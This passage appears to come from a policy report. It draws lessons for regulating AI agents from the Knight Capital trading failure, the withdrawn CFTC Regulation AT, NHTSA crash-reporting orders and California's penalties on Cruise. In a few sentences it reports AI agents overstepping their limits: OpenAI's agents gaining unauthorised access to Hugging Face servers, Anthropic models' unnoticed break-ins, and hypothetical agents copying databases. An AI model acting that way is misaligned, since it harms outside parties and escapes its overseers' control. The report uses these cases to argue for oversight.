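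The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, nearly went bankrupt in 45 minutes. Some of its customers' orders were eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, from the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation, explains that those orders triggered a known defect in the software that sent Knight's orders to the market. The software stopped registering when orders had been filled, so it kept sending more.

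City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight sent four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It sent about 1,500 orders per second, too many for anyone to review. Investment Executive reported that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

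The SEC found that Knight had reviewed its controls largely by listing them and checking that they worked as intended. Knight hadn't concentrated on what might happen if its order software malfunctioned, and it had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. It also lacked an adequate written description of its controls, and its chief executive hadn't made the required certification for 2012.

These findings suggest a risk in designing notices for AI agents. The wholesaler could accurately list System C's payment limit, approval rule and log without considering what would happen if the agent repeated a payment because it never received the confirmation. If the wholesaler also had to state the worst thing the agent could do in an hour, and what would stop it, it would have to consider that failure.

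Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* says this was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls. Companies that run AI agents may lose less from their own mistakes, because the damage can fall on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to its servers.

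### Why Regulation AT never took effect

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. It began asking about automated trading after the "flash crash" of May 2010 and Knight's failure. In 2013 it asked the industry more than 120 questions, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015 and revised the proposal in 2016.

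Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed and later withdrew, would have created an access-based register. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), certain traders would have had to register because of how they traded and reached the market, even if they held no customers' money. They would have had to give the CFTC their source code without a subpoena. The proposal also specified the kinds of risk control that exchanges, brokers and others would have had to use.

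The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the original proposal (CFTC, 2020). Objections included the registration of traders, the source-code provisions, the three layers of risk controls, and a single set of detailed rules for very different firms. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal (FIA, *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, 2020).

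The CFTC replaced its proposed Regulation AT with three principles for exchanges, finalized in December 2020. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions, apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they reach the market, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles don't require traders to register or hand over their code. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* observed that exchanges might not need new controls because they had already developed their own.

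Regulation AT was withdrawn before it took effect, so it provides little evidence about whether a register of automated traders would have worked. Its withdrawal does suggest which demands companies will resist. A trading firm's source code contains the strategies it uses to make money, whereas a spending limit reveals much less. The specimen notice for System C doesn't require any code, which should make it easier to defend.

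The exchanges' existing controls also make it hard to measure what the law has added. If fewer programs run out of control today, that may be due as much to the exchanges and the memory of Knight's losses as to the regulators.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set limits, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

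NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets these deadlines, which run from when the company has notice of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
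| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

NHTSA justifies stricter duties at higher levels of automation in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because those systems do all of the driving themselves. An AI law could likewise require more reports for an agent that acts alone than for one whose user approves each step.

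Two details of the order would be useful in a law on agents. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back just before impact. An AI law could similarly count a payment as the agent's even if an employee clicked "approve" at the last moment. The order also defines "notice" to include unverified information from any source, such as a news report or a customer's complaint. By that standard, OpenAI had notice of its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May.

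The order also covers prototypes, but only on public roads, so a crash on a private test track doesn't require a report. The open internet could serve as the equivalent boundary for AI agents. A company could then test an unreleased agent in a sealed sandbox without reporting what it broke there, but would have to report any attack by the agent on someone outside it.

### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA kept the order but made reporting easier. Companies no longer have to file an empty report in months without a crash or send several reports about the same crash, and they have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls speculation early in President Trump's second term that NHTSA would repeal the order.

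NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it lengthened the deadline because the one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after an especially serious crash. Legislators choosing between 72 hours and 15 days for AI incidents should therefore ask how soon the agency receiving the reports will read them. A shorter deadline is justified when an AI agent is still running out of control on other companies' systems and officials are on duty to respond.

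The amended order is fairly cheap to follow. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year from around 110 companies, at two hours each. It puts the total at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319, and the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report. A report on an AI agent might take longer, because someone would have to reconstruct its actions from a log, but judging by these figures, a short form need not be a serious burden.

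In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. Without a further extension, the reporting duty ends in April 2028.

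### What the reports can and can't show

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page lists serious problems with the crash data. Cars at Levels 3 to 5 tend to have advanced sensors and recording equipment, so their makers can usually report a crash quickly and in detail. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many transmit little information, so their makers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on.

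A manufacturer with better equipment may therefore appear to have more crashes. AI companies that monitored their agents closely would likewise appear to have more incidents. The developer of System C's model is in a similar position to a Level 2 carmaker, which is another reason to put the duty on the wholesaler.

Companies have also misclassified systems, reporting Level 2 systems as higher-level ones and higher-level systems as Level 2. This is a bad sign for a law that would rely on autonomy levels for AI agents, which are probably harder to classify. Vehicle levels come from a published engineering standard and depend largely on how the manufacturer built the car, while an administrator can change an agent's autonomy with a setting.

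The reports don't include how many vehicles each company operates or how far they travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them. A company with 20 crashes over 1 million miles has four times the crash rate of a company with 50 crashes over 10 million miles, but the reports would show only that it had fewer crashes. A register of agents could avoid this problem by counting the systems in use before anything goes wrong, and it would be even more useful if companies also reported roughly how many payments or other consequential actions their agents took.

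NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations. This is good evidence that officials use the reports, though it comes from the agency that runs the programme. It doesn't establish that the order has reduced crashes, and the data can't show whether it has because they don't include mileage.

The order also doesn't require a report when a driverless car causes harm without crashing, such as by blocking an ambulance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. NHTSA has declined to add near misses to the order because reporting them would create extra work for companies. A similar rule for AI agents would miss more, since an agent that finds a database password and doesn't use it has revealed a serious weakness without causing any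 damage.

The US has collected these reports for five years without a national standard for how automated cars should drive. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA now hopes to complete one before Trump leaves office. Legislators could likewise require notices about AI agents before detailed safety standards exist.

### California's permits and the penalties on Cruise

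California requires permission before a driverless car goes into service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight vehicle standards in July 2026, but Zoox must still obtain state permission to launch its service.

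Cruise, the driverless-car company owned mainly by General Motors, lost its permission after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. The company added that information the next month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) says Cruise also failed to share a key video with California regulators.

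The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty almost a year after the crash. The *Consent Order*, the settlement that set this penalty, records that Cruise checked its earlier reports and amended four.

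Cruise also had to submit a plan for better reporting and, for two years, tell NHTSA about traffic violations and every software update, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The duty to report updates resembles a duty to report changes in access, but NHTSA imposed it only after Cruise had broken the basic rule. An AI regulator could likewise ask most companies for occasional notices and require companies that had misled it to report every change.

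The suspension came much sooner than the fines and probably hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the business. Regulators could catch the omission partly because the crash happened on a city street and left an injured victim and a video recording. If System C's log were the only record of an accident, the wholesaler could leave out the worst part with much less risk.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

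Trading and vehicle rules benefit from conditions that AI agents meet only in part:

| Condition | Trading | Vehicles | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators know the companies | Licensed investment firms and brokers | 106 companies named in the order | True of large developers and payment companies, but not most deployers |
| Actions pass through a place others can observe | Exchanges | Public roads | True of payments, but not commands on a company's own servers |
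| There is a clear unit to count | An order | A crash or a vehicle | A payment; no agreed unit for shell commands or linked agents |
| Harm comes to light | Losses appear quickly | Victims, police and owners notice | Sometimes visible only in a log |
| A regulator can withdraw permission | Firm's licence | State permit | Usually no permission to withdraw |

Payments meet most of these conditions. A payment company could apply limits before money moves and notify a regulator of serious disruptions, much as exchanges do for trading programs. The wholesaler has no licence for a regulator to revoke, but the payment company could cancel the agent's credentials.

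System C's shell meets almost none of them. The wholesaler will notice if the agent deletes the customer database, but it may not notice if the agent copies it, just as Anthropic missed its own models' break-ins for months. A regulator would have to rely much more on audits and employees' reports for this kind of access.

Large AI developers are easier to regulate than most companies that use their models, because there are few of them and a government can name them in an order, as NHTSA did with carmakers. NHTSA served its original order on 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and it adds or removes companies as the industry changes. An AI agency could start with the largest model developers, the makers of popular agents and the companies that process agents' payments. The wholesaler wouldn't be on that list, so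 the agency would still need a separate reporting duty, or the payment company's records, to learn about System C.
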